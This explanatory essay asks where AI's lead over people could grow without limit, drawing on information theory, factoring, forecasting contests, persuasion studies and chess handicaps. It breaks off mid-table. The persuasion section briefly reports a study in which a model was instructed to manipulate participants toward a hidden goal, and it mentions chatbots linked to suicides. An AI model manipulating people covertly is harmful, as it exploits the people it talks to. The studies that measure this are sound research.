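# Mathematics, software, cryptography and design: domains where AI may outpace people without limit

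## What makes a gap in ability bounded or unbounded?

How much a difference in ability affects results depends on the task. A task's *ceiling* is the best possible performance, and its *headroom* is the distance between the best human performance and that ceiling. A machine far more intelligent than any person can win only narrowly when headroom is small, but its lead can keep growing with its ability when headroom is large or the task has no ceiling. Mathematics, software, codebreaking and the design of molecules and machines are the usual candidates for a growing lead, because their difficulty seems to lie almost entirely in finding the answer, and very little in luck.

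If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the best strategy for predicting it is to call heads on every flip, which is right 60% of the time. A child can follow this strategy, and a superintelligence that knows only the bias can do no better.

Recovering two large primes from their product, a number 2,048 binary digits long, involves no luck, because the product completely determines the primes. RSA, an encryption system that banks and websites rely on, is safe only as long as nobody can recover them. In late November 2026, rumours spread that an American AI laboratory had succeeded. The rumours did not prove true, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. The Anthropic paper that some readers had feared did not concern RSA at all, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*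 (2026).

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) draws the same contrast with a computer whose program the observer knows. She may be unsure of its output because it depends on a coin toss she did not see, or because it depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, which she has not worked out. Her uncertainty about the toss is *irreducible noise*, which remains even for a perfect reasoner with all the available information. Her uncertainty about the digit is *computational uncertainty*, which more reasoning could remove because the available information already settles the answer.

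### Counting the bits

Information theory gives the distinction numbers. Let X be what a predictor knows and Y what she wants to predict. The entropy H(Y) measures her average uncertainty about Y in bits: 1 bit for a fair coin, 0 for a foregone conclusion. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is what remains once she knows X, and this is the irreducible noise. The difference is the predictable part:

E = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

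Gaining those E bits requires knowing something about X. To measure how much, we can sort the possible values of X into groups, so that two values share a group exactly when they lead to the same probabilities for Y. Knowing the group is then as useful for predicting Y as knowing X itself. In *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000) call these groups causal states and call their entropy, C, the statistical complexity. They define both for a process in time, with X as its past and Y as its future, but the construction works for any pair. C is the least information, on average, that a predictor needs to predict Y as well as X allows. According to *What Is a Macrostate*, complete knowledge of the causal state removes E bits of uncertainty, and the prediction requires C bits. E can never exceed C, because everything X reveals about Y is contained in the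 group, but it can be much smaller. The ratio E/C is the *predictive efficiency*, the amount of uncertainty removed per bit of knowledge.

A toy case shows how low it can go. Someone flips a fair coin 100 times, counts the heads, k, and then flips a second coin whose chance of heads is k/100. X is the record of the first 100 flips, and Y is the result of the last flip.

- To anyone who has not seen the record, the last flip is an even bet, so H(Y) = 1 bit.
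- The record helps very little, since k falls between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time and the last coin is then nearly fair. A coin with chance p of heads, where p is close to ½, has an entropy of about 1 − (2/ln 2)(p − ½)². The average of (p − ½)² over all records is 0.0025. Multiplying by 2/ln 2, or 2.885, gives E ≈ 0.007 bits.
- Two records belong to the same group exactly when they contain the same number of heads, so C is the entropy of k, which is ½ log₂(2πe × 25) ≈ 4.37 bits.

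The efficiency is about 0.0017. A perfect predictor calls the last flip correctly 54% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who never looked at the record. Remembering only which side came up more often takes about 1 bit, gives the same 54% accuracy and captures over 60% of E. The other 3.37 bits of knowledge improve the stated odds by less than 0.003 bits.

The same calculation gives a very different result for the product of two primes. Let X be the 2,048-bit product and Y the pair of 1,024-bit primes that produce it. There are about 2^2,025 such pairs, so H(Y) is about 2,025 bits. The product determines the pair, so H(Y|X) is zero and E is the full 2,025 bits. No two products have the same factors, so each product is its own causal state and C is also 2,025 bits. The predictive efficiency is therefore 1, the highest possible value, even though factoring is hard enough to have protected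 bank transfers for decades.

The arithmetic is correct, but C measures how much a predictor has to know, and factoring is hard because it takes so long to get from the product to the primes. Entropy doesn't capture that difficulty because it is built on the laws of probability, which treat every computation as already done. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, the statement 1 + 1 = 2 logically implies every truth about the digits of π, so those laws require a perfect reasoner to be as sure of each digit as she is of 1 + 1 = 2.

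Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) address this in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They set a limit T on computing time and measure how much uncertainty remains for the best program that runs within it. The best program is the one with the smallest total of its own length and the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with it. The remaining uncertainty, H_T, depends on the observer. Their clearest example is the pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string in which no efficient test can find a pattern. If a generator stretches 256 random bits into a million, the ordinary entropy of the output is still at most 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to polynomial time (running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length), the entropy is close to the full length of the string. The theorem describes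 what happens as seeds grow long, and it assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

For factoring, H_T(Y|X) is large for a weak computer and zero for a strong enough one, while H(Y|X) is zero for both. The difference H_T(Y|X) − H(Y|X) is a reasonable measure of computational uncertainty, and a stronger reasoner can gain an advantage by reducing it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes a similar point about codebreaking, where decrypting an intercepted message can "create usable information". In classical information theory, no processing of data can create information.

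### What puts a ceiling on a task

A gap in ability can be bounded even in a task without noise. Tic-tac-toe involves no chance, yet two careful children will draw every time, as would two superintelligences.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses tic-tac-toe as an example of a task so easy that people already do it almost perfectly. The paper focuses more on tasks so hard that even a superintelligence would do badly, such as predicting chaotic systems. Small measurement errors grow exponentially in these systems, so each tenfold improvement in measurement precision extends reliable prediction by the same amount of time. Even if the equations are deterministic, nobody measures with perfect precision, so the outcome eventually looks random to the forecaster. This is one reason to expect little room for improvement in forecasting.

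A single task can saturate, meaning that more general ability no longer improves performance on it, even if its domain as a whole does not. *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a post on the forum LessWrong, models the chance of success at any one task as an S-shaped (logistic) curve in the logarithm of computing power. Suppose that ten times the computing power multiplies the odds of success by ten. Successive tenfold increases then take a solver from 1% to 9%, 50%, 91% and 99%, after which it has almost no room to improve. On a harder task, the same solver may still be at 1%. This is a model, not a measurement, but it explains why two solvers with very different abilities can get similar test scores if the tasks are all easy for both or hopeless for both. A domain as a whole saturates only if it runs out of harder tasks that somebody wants done.

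Physical laws also limit ability. No engineer can build a heat engine more efficient than Carnot's limit allows. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop past human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) stress that even progress far beyond that level would not make AI omnipotent. They decline to assume that it could cure ageing or rearrange matter at will with tiny robots. Physical laws limit computation too. Erasing one bit of memory at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A machine that tried all 2²⁵⁶ keys of a modern cipher, erasing a single bit per key, would need over a trillion times the energy that the Sun will give off in its lifetime. Computers that never erase anything could in principle avoid this energy use, but they would still need time to try all the keys.

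The cipher example illustrates the most important limit where noise is low, which is the amount of computation a search requires. When the work doubles with every unit added to a problem's size, a solver with a million times the computing power can handle problems only 20 units larger. A large lead on such problems requires a more efficient method, if one exists.

Factoring has shortcuts, and the amount of computation they need is fairly well known. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number, using an optimised version of a known method, the general number field sieve. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that the computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth some $414,000. The same month an Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, used the company's model Claude to help break an 896-bit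 challenge, again without finding a faster method, The Straits Times reported. Cook's *New RSA number factored* estimates that a 2,048-bit key would take roughly ten billion times the effort of RSA-260, which would cost about four quadrillion dollars at the same price per unit of work. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year over the long run. If that rate continued, factoring a 2,048-bit key would cost in about 57 years what factoring RSA-260 costs today.

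Limits set by how much computation a search takes are provisional, because they depend on the methods people know, and a stronger reasoner may know better ones. In November 2026 Google published a paper in which its agent system Cogentic presents a proof of a stronger guarantee on how long factoring can take. It would improve on one that the mathematicians Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance established in 1992. When the paper appeared, Google had not yet released the files that would let others check the proof by computer. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) explains that the 1992 result guaranteed that a certain method would finish within a certain time, but did not rule out a much faster one. If the new proof is correct, it narrows the gap between what mathematicians can prove and what the number field sieve already appears to achieve. Even then,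 it breaks no real keys. Irreducible noise, by contrast, sets a limit that better methods can't overcome once a reasoner has all the available information.

Formal, engineered and designed domains typically combine low noise with a long search. In formal domains, such as mathematics and board games, stated rules determine every answer. In engineered domains, such as software and cryptographic systems, people have built the object to follow known rules. In designed domains, such as molecules, materials and machines, the rules are laws of nature, but the solver chooses the object and can favour designs whose behaviour she can predict.

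### Three meanings of "unbounded"

People who call AI's potential lead unbounded may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The strongest claim is that there is no ceiling on ability, meaning that for any solver, there is some problem it cannot solve but a more able solver could. Factoring numbers of every length fits this description because there is always a longer number, but factoring one particular 2,048-bit number does not, because the task is complete once a solver finds the two primes.

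The AI researcher François Chollet has argued that intelligence itself has a ceiling. In remarks quoted in Noah Smith's newsletter Noahpinion, he describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound, so that improving it is more like "making the ball rounder" than making a tower taller. Even if he is right, a bounded ratio doesn't limit output when the input can grow, and Chollet grants that machines will have greater speed and larger working memories. He adds that people can mostly get these advantages too, through external tools. That reply is more convincing for a task a person can split up and hand to a calculator than for a proof whose hundreds of steps someone has to keep in mind at once.

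A weaker claim is that a ceiling exists but lies far above people. Chess has finitely many positions, so perfect play exists and no program can surpass it, but programs overtook the best human players long ago. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept chess as such a case but think these cases are rare. In many other areas, they argue, error is largely irreducible and trained people already work close to the limit. This argument about noise has little force where H(Y|X) is close to zero. Something other than noise must set the ceiling there, and watching AI improve will not reveal how high it is. Genewein and colleagues note that frictions in finite systems usually bend runaway growth into an S-curve, and the early part of an S-curve looks like growth without limit.

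The remaining claim is that the lead's *practical value keeps growing*. This can be false even where there is no ceiling. Once a solver can factor every key in use, the ability to factor keys a thousand times longer is worth very little. The claim can also be true where the ceiling is low, as with the coin whose last flip nobody can call correctly more than 54% of the time. If a gambler sees a fresh record of 100 flips before each bet, gets even odds and stakes the best fraction of her money, her wealth will grow, on average, by E doublings per bet. This follows from a general result John Kelly proved in 1956. With E at 0.007 bits, she doubles her money about every 140 bets, as long as someone will bet against her.

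Value can also grow without any increase in intelligence. Noahpinion argues that more data centres mean more agents working in parallel, which could transform an economy even if no single agent became much cleverer than a person. Conversely, bottlenecks can limit the value of greater intelligence. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models the "marginal returns to intelligence" in a research field as depending on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how much the remaining tasks hold back the rest. In the simplest case, if AI does 90% of a field's work instantly and the other 10% must follow at its old pace, the field moves ten times faster, and making the AI more capable at its 90% adds nothing.

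## Why might forecasting and persuasion leave little room above human experts?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple software to help them. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They give both as examples of tasks where irreducible noise leaves little room to improve on trained people.

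Narayanan and Kapoor argue that chess differs because it rewards speed, while few real tasks require long, fast chains of calculation. When a task does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and leave people in charge of the rest. They concede that their predictions are imprecise, and they are unsure how much to allow for familiar human weaknesses, such as limited patience in persuaders or poor calibration in forecasters (for example, when only 70% of the events they call 80% likely happen).

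### The argument from chaos

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that world events are noisy because large systems with many interacting people are chaotic, at least in a loose sense.

A textbook model of an insect population shows how fast small errors can grow in a chaotic system. If x is this year's population as a fraction of the largest possible, next year's is 4x(1 − x). Suppose the population starts at 0.3 and a forecaster measures it as 0.300001. Her forecast is still close after 10 years (0.0430, against a true figure of 0.0434) but far off after 20 (0.033, against 0.942). Her error doubles in a typical year, so measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend her useful forecasts by only about ten years. Beyond that, she might as well forecast the long-run average of 0.5, which requires no measurement and little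 skill.

Barak and Edelman expect the same pattern in most forecasting, where sophisticated methods beat simple ones by a wide margin up to some horizon, but nothing beats a rule of thumb beyond it. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's advice that forecasters skip questions that simple rules already answer or that are too unpredictable to forecast, and focus on those in between.

They therefore expect AI's advantage to lie in work that can be judged on its own merits soon after it is produced, such as a program, a bridge design or a scientific paper. They expect an AI engineer to be worth far more than an AI chief executive, because the success of a company's ten-year strategy depends on events too far ahead to forecast and can't be judged early.

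Barak and Edelman's evidence from human careers is weaker than the chaos argument. In Swedish army entrance tests, men who became chief executives of large companies had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and members of parliament about 0.7, compared with 1.2 for doctors. Barak and Edelman say that if leadership depended mainly on processing information, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. But boards and voters select for many things besides test scores, and a comparison among people is weak evidence about a reasoner far outside the human range. Short-term work is also hard to separate from long-term work. A reader of their essay pointed out that the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a route to the Poincaré conjecture whose value was far from obvious until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

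A bigger gap in the argument is that chaos implies a limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast, but not where that limit is. For weather it is about 15 days, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). For politics nobody knows, but ordinary forecasters were clearly not close to it. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the same article, superforecasters (the small group of people who do best in forecasting tournaments) could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

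### How far above people could the limit be?

The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid AI progress, accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible, but in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* it sees no reason to place the limit at the human level. The group argues that someone looking for the peak of forecasting would have picked professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters in 2020. Each was the best anyone had seen, but was soon surpassed. The group adds that evolution had no particular reason to make people as good at forecasting as anything could be. It does grant that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well, and that the remaining room for improvement "may not be very much". Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) is more optimistic, arguing that the limits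 to prediction are real but still leave room for substantial improvement on people.

The history of broken records shows that earlier guesses about the limit were too low, but not how much room is left. A 2010 study by Goel, Reeves and colleagues suggests that the room might be small. They compared prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, with very simple statistical models. The markets' typical error (the root mean squared error) was only about 3% lower than the models' for American football games and 6% lower for films' box office takings. Since people with money at stake did only slightly better than the simple models, those models may already capture most of what anyone can know in advance.

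The writer Scott Alexander disputes this reading in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026). He argues that football leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep games close, so even a large advance in forecasting skill looks small. Adding the teams' win-loss records to a model based only on which team was at home improved it by 0.8 percentage points, and the market improved on that by another 0.4. The market's edge was half as large as the gain from knowing how good the teams were. Goel, Reeves and colleagues had anticipated this objection. When they looked only at games between a winning team and a losing one, the markets' advantage over the win-loss model remained small.

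Alexander also compares Brier scores, which average the squared distance between a forecast and what happened. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. In the football data, the markets beat constant 50% forecasts by 0.04, while professional forecasters on the website Metaculus, whose questions are mostly geopolitical, beat them by 0.13. So politics is more predictable than football, though part of the difference comes from easy questions. Anyone can say that the United States probably won't bomb Canada next month, so a superhuman forecaster has no extra room to do better on such questions.

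To estimate the ceiling, Alexander uses a scale loosely based on Metaculus's comparisons of AI with people. GPT-4 and the average person score 0, constant 50% forecasts score −20, professional forecasters 35 and perfect foresight 100. Samotsvety, perhaps the world's best forecasting team, gets between 40 and 50. He then asks where AI would level off under three different assumptions:

- If AI improves on the best people by as much as the 2010 markets improved on simple models, it levels off at **56**.
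- If it improves on Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety improved on ordinary superforecasters, it reaches **65**.
- If top forecasters are as far from perfect play as chess grandmasters seem to be, it reaches **85**.

These are rough analogies that Alexander worked out partly with AI help, so none of them measures the ceiling. In market terms, if skilled traders have priced an event at 50% and it is going to happen, the AI would on average give that event a probability of 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the analogy.

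An average of this kind understates how far the AI disagrees with the market, because even a good forecaster will sometimes move away from the market price in the wrong direction. If the AI is well calibrated and its forecasts for events the market prices at 50% have variance V, its average confidence in the ones that happen is ½ + 2V. An average of 54% gives V = 0.02, so the AI's forecasts typically differ from the market's by about 14 points. For an average of 62%, they differ by about 24 points. By Kelly's formula, a gambler with even the smallest of these edges could double her money roughly every 17 even-odds bets, compared with 140 for the coin in the earlier example, provided that her own bets did not move the price.

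### AI draws level at forecasting

Claims that AI had matched expert forecasters came before there was good evidence for them. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described a system that was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.108 against their 0.111. But it was tested on questions that had already resolved, and *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review, notes that answers can leak into such tests through search results or a model's training data.

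Live contests avoid that problem. Metaculus gives a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the best AI forecasting programs, or bots, the same questions before anyone knows the answers. Wilson (2026) published the latest scores in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on 1 December. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | Statistically significant lead for the professionals? |
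|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap as large as the summer one about 94% of the time. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

Other contests have had similar results. In July 2026, Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning that summer's Metaculus Cup. A bot won the cup on 5 September, and other bots came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times reported that the winning bot's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The cup's human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and with only about fifty questions, luck strongly affects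 the rankings.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main source of the claim that AI has matched superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them.

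Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to that baseline in *Not So Fast* because the superforecasters worked largely alone, though trials show that teams do better, and hardly updated their forecasts. The company also suspects that AI systems copy market prices, since one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) gives some support to its suspicion. As of 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and none had reliably beaten the market price supplied with the question once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The price may be near the ceiling, or people and machines may not yet have found a good way to improve on it.

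Large trading profits don't necessarily show that an AI forecasts more accurately than people. One developer at the AI forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander attributes such results partly to diligence, because an AI can search hundreds of markets every week and find far more mispriced bets than an equally accurate person would. People also choose which results to talk about, so the ones we hear of may not be typical.

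The forecasting prediction still holds in December 2026, but only because it says AI won't pull clearly ahead, and AI has just drawn level. Parity is consistent with both a ceiling near the human level and continued improvement past it. Alexander expects the next year to indicate which is happening and the next two to settle it. He puts the odds at about 70–30 that AI will go far beyond people. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with Preseen, notes that the bots still can't read some web pages that people can, a mundane reason to expect further gains. Human forecasters are improving too. Professionals use language models, and the Metaculus review cites an experiment in which an AI assistant made people's forecasts 24–28% more accurate.

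Most of these contests involve short-term questions. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) lists the kinds of forecast for which nobody has shown that AI matches the best people, including the effects of a policy, events decades away and the progress of AI itself. Earlier that summer, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics during 2026, and AI solved one in September.

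### AI pulls ahead at persuasion

Barak and Edelman also doubted that an advantage in intelligence helps much with persuasion, giving the example of trying to talk a child out of a toy. For ordinary political argument, the evidence now suggests that it does.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A conversation typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

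Random members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants moved them by 7.2. A group of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points. The debaters chose the topics themselves, did an average of eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000, but AI still beat them by 4.6 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters used more facts afterwards and reached 9.7 points, though the improvement was not statistically significant. The AI still led by 4.1 points. Across the first two experiments, none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

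The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters had needed about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and delays, it lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters. Its advantage therefore seems to come from delivering more information in the same conversation, and there is no sign that it argues better word for word. This challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed matters in only a few real tasks. It also suggests that the advantage is limited by how fast people can read.

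*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments from 2025 in which the amount of factual information in an AI's replies mattered more for persuasion than personalisation or model size. In other experiments that year, AI persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

None of this refutes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because people lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says their persuasion claim is "already being falsified", citing a 2025 study in which GPT-4 usually out-argued people in debates, but the people in that study also had nothing to lose by changing their minds. The essay also mentions much more serious cases, suicides and an assassination attempt linked to chatbots, but these don't show how much the chatbot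 contributed or whether a trained person would have been less persuasive.

Some persuasion experiments involve real money. In the last experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already set such tests aside because people often give to charity voluntarily.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot had more influence over which product participants picked than over whether they wanted to pay for one. Participants chose sponsored products 26.8% of the time when the chatbot only listed them first. They chose them 55.5% of the time when it actively promoted them, even though labels identified the products as sponsored and the researchers had warned participants about the promotion. But when participants could keep the product or take cash instead,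 the chatbot did not significantly raise sales.

Akbulut and colleagues studied harmful manipulation by testing Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, with questions about public policy, finance and health. In some conditions they told the model to use manipulative techniques in pursuit of a hidden goal. It changed both beliefs and behaviour, including decisions about money, but the comparison group read information cards, so the experiment can't show whether AI manipulates better than a trained person. The researchers also kept any harm small, because inflicting real harm on participants would be unethical. For the same reason, researchers can't test the persuasion prediction directly by having AI and trained people compete to talk strangers into something clearly bad for them.

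## How far above people have game programs got?

Board games such as chess, checkers and Go have no dice or hidden cards, so irreducible noise can't limit a player. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997. The almost thirty years of chess since then should help show whether a lead in a noise-free domain can keep growing or has a ceiling.

### What a rating gap means

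Chess players measure strength by *Elo rating*, a scale on which the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A player rated d points above her opponent can expect an average score per game of

S = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64%, and a player rated 400 points above is expected to score 91%. In late 2023 the best chess program, Stockfish, was rated 3545 and the best human, Magnus Carlsen, was rated 2839, according to Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. That 706-point gap gives Carlsen an expected score of 1.7%, equivalent to drawing one game in about 30 and losing the rest.

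Carlsen has since slipped to 2804 in the December 2026 world rankings, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026). In May, the volunteer testers at CCRL (2026) rated Stockfish at 3792 in fast games. The 988-point difference would give Carlsen an expected score of 0.3%, but the two ratings come from different scales. Ratings only describe results within a pool of players who meet each other, and top programs hardly ever play people on even terms any more. Ratings also vary between the same testers' lists. In Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, Stockfish 18 has 4093 points in one variant of chess with a shuffled starting position and 3829 in another. The gap between Stockfish and Carlsen can't be estimated much more precisely than 700 to 1,000 points.

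### Why ratings bunch up near perfect play

Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly, though nobody has proved it. Suppose a program draws 19 of 20 games against a perfect player and loses the other one. The perfect player scores 52.5%, a lead of only 17 Elo points. It may see much more on the board, but it can't get a bigger rating lead over an opponent that so rarely makes a losing mistake.

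Top programs already show this squeeze. *Diary STC rating list* (Schröder, 2026) reports 27,000 quick games between the latest Stockfish and other strong programs. Stockfish won 8,937, lost 1,358 and drew the remaining 62%. Counting each draw as half a win, it scored 64%, which the rating formula converts to a lead of 100 points over its opponents. If we leave out the draws, it won 87% of the remaining games, and the same formula gives a lead of 327 points.

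A small rating gap between two programs can mean that they are about equally good, or that both are too good to lose often, and you can't tell which from the ratings alone.

### How much material can a program give away?

A handicap gets around the problem. The stronger player starts without some of her pieces, and the fair handicap is the one at which both sides score 50%. Players ranked each other this way before Elo ratings existed, according to ChessBase's *Komodo 9 odds matches against GMs* (2015). The program starts from a losing position and can recover only if its opponent makes mistakes, so the weaker player is no longer protected by how often the game ends in a draw.

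Scott Alexander uses pawn handicaps in his comparison of top forecasters with chess grandmasters. When programs first beat the best human players, a handicap of one pawn was enough for people to win again. On Astral Codex Ten, he puts the current figure at 2.4 pawns and says programs are gaining the third pawn somewhat more slowly than they gained the first two.

Handicap matches show how much chess programs have improved. In 2008 the program Rybka drew 4–4 with a grandmaster after giving up a pawn and the first move, but lost 4–0 to a weaker master when it gave up a knight. In 2020 the program Komodo gave up a knight against the grandmaster David Smerdon and lost 5–1. In January 2025 a version of the open-source program Leela Chess Zero gave up a knight against Fabiano Caruana, the world number two, and won 8½–½ in games with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move. In the same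 month it narrowly lost a slow match at the same handicap to another grandmaster, Joel Benjamin. Both 2025 results appear in Blass (2025), *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*.

Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs these handicap programs on two home computers, estimates in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) that a missing knight is worth about 3 pawns, a rook 4 and a queen 8. The results then depend heavily on how long the human has to think:

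| Time per player | Handicap | Human opponents | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Queen (8 pawns) | Rated over 3000 for one-minute games on the website Lichess | 338, 50, 58 | Blass |
| Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Rook (4 pawns) | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 39, 11, 9 | Leela Chess Zero |
| 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Rook (4 pawns) | Club players to International Masters, average rating 2166 | 18, 8, 5 | Leela Chess Zero |
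| Slow ("classical") | Knight (3 pawns) | Joel Benjamin | 1, 5, 2 | Blass |

Leela's lead depends on how much time the human has, so no single figure describes it. Leela takes only a second or two per move, even in the slow games, so extra time mostly helps the human avoid mistakes. Kaufman thinks a slow match at knight odds would be fair for a grandmaster rated about 2600, so a player of Carlsen's strength should need less than a knight, which fits Alexander's 2.4 pawns. In one-minute games, even queen odds are not enough for most of the world's fastest players.

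A growing handicap reflects a program's skill at exploiting human weaknesses as well as its skill at chess. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an article on Lichess, explains that the program chooses moves a perfect opponent would punish, because people are likely to respond badly. If it assumed perfect replies when playing with a handicap, it would rate every move as losing and have no basis for choosing one. Kaufman expects handicap programs to improve much faster than ordinary ones, which suggests that programs can still get much better at exploiting human weaknesses, even as more games without a handicap end in draws.

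People can learn to exploit the program too. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a prize for the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 fast games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Several grandmasters failed. Jeffery Xiong was behind after his first day but kept playing and finished 20–14 ahead. A sceptic in the forum thread *at classical time control(assume for the discussion 90+30)* expects players to learn to exploit the program in slow chess as well, and guesses that the fair handicap for the best players is between two pawns and a knight.

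Alexander asked Claude Fable, Anthropic's AI model, how much further programs could go. It guessed that perfect play would level off at 3 to 5 pawns above grandmasters and that no program could ever win without its queen. Alexander couldn't follow its reasoning. The one-minute games already show that the claim about the queen is wrong when people have little time, but it may well be right when they have hours to think.

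### Does the trend show diminishing returns?

In a 2018 blog post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Edward Felten pointed out that the ratings of chess programs had risen in a nearly straight line for over 30 years, even though computing power and the efficiency of algorithms had both grown exponentially in that time.

Felten was responding to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued that a machine cleverer than people could design a still cleverer one, and so "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Felten replied that if designing machines is like playing chess, each gain in a machine's intelligence speeds up further progress by less than the one before. He calculated that if the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of current intelligence, intelligence after time T grows like T log T, barely faster than linearly.

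The trouble is that Elo is itself a logarithmic scale. Rearranging the formula, the ratio of points won to points lost is

S / (1 − S) = 10^(d/400)

Every 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten, so when the rating climbs in a straight line, the ratio grows exponentially. We could plot either one on Felten's graph without changing any of the results.

For the ratio to grow as fast as computing power, it would have to double with each doubling of computing power, a gain of 120 rating points. In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11 would be an even match for the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, so if Stockfish's lead was then roughly 700 points, each doubling was worth about 70, and a thousandfold increase in computing power multiplied the ratio by only about 56. On this rough estimate, returns diminish,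 but much less severely than the straight line makes it look. Draws may also account for part of the shortfall.

The choice of scale matters for recent progress too. Version 12 of Stockfish won at least ten pairs of games for each pair it lost to its predecessor, a gain of about 130 points, as Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. (Testers play each opening twice with colours swapped, and count the two games as a pair.) Stockfish 16 had a slightly better ratio, up to 12 to 1, but gained at most 50 points. Later releases look steady in rating points and less so in pairs:

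| Stockfish version | Largest gain over previous version | Pairs won per pair lost |
|---|---|---|
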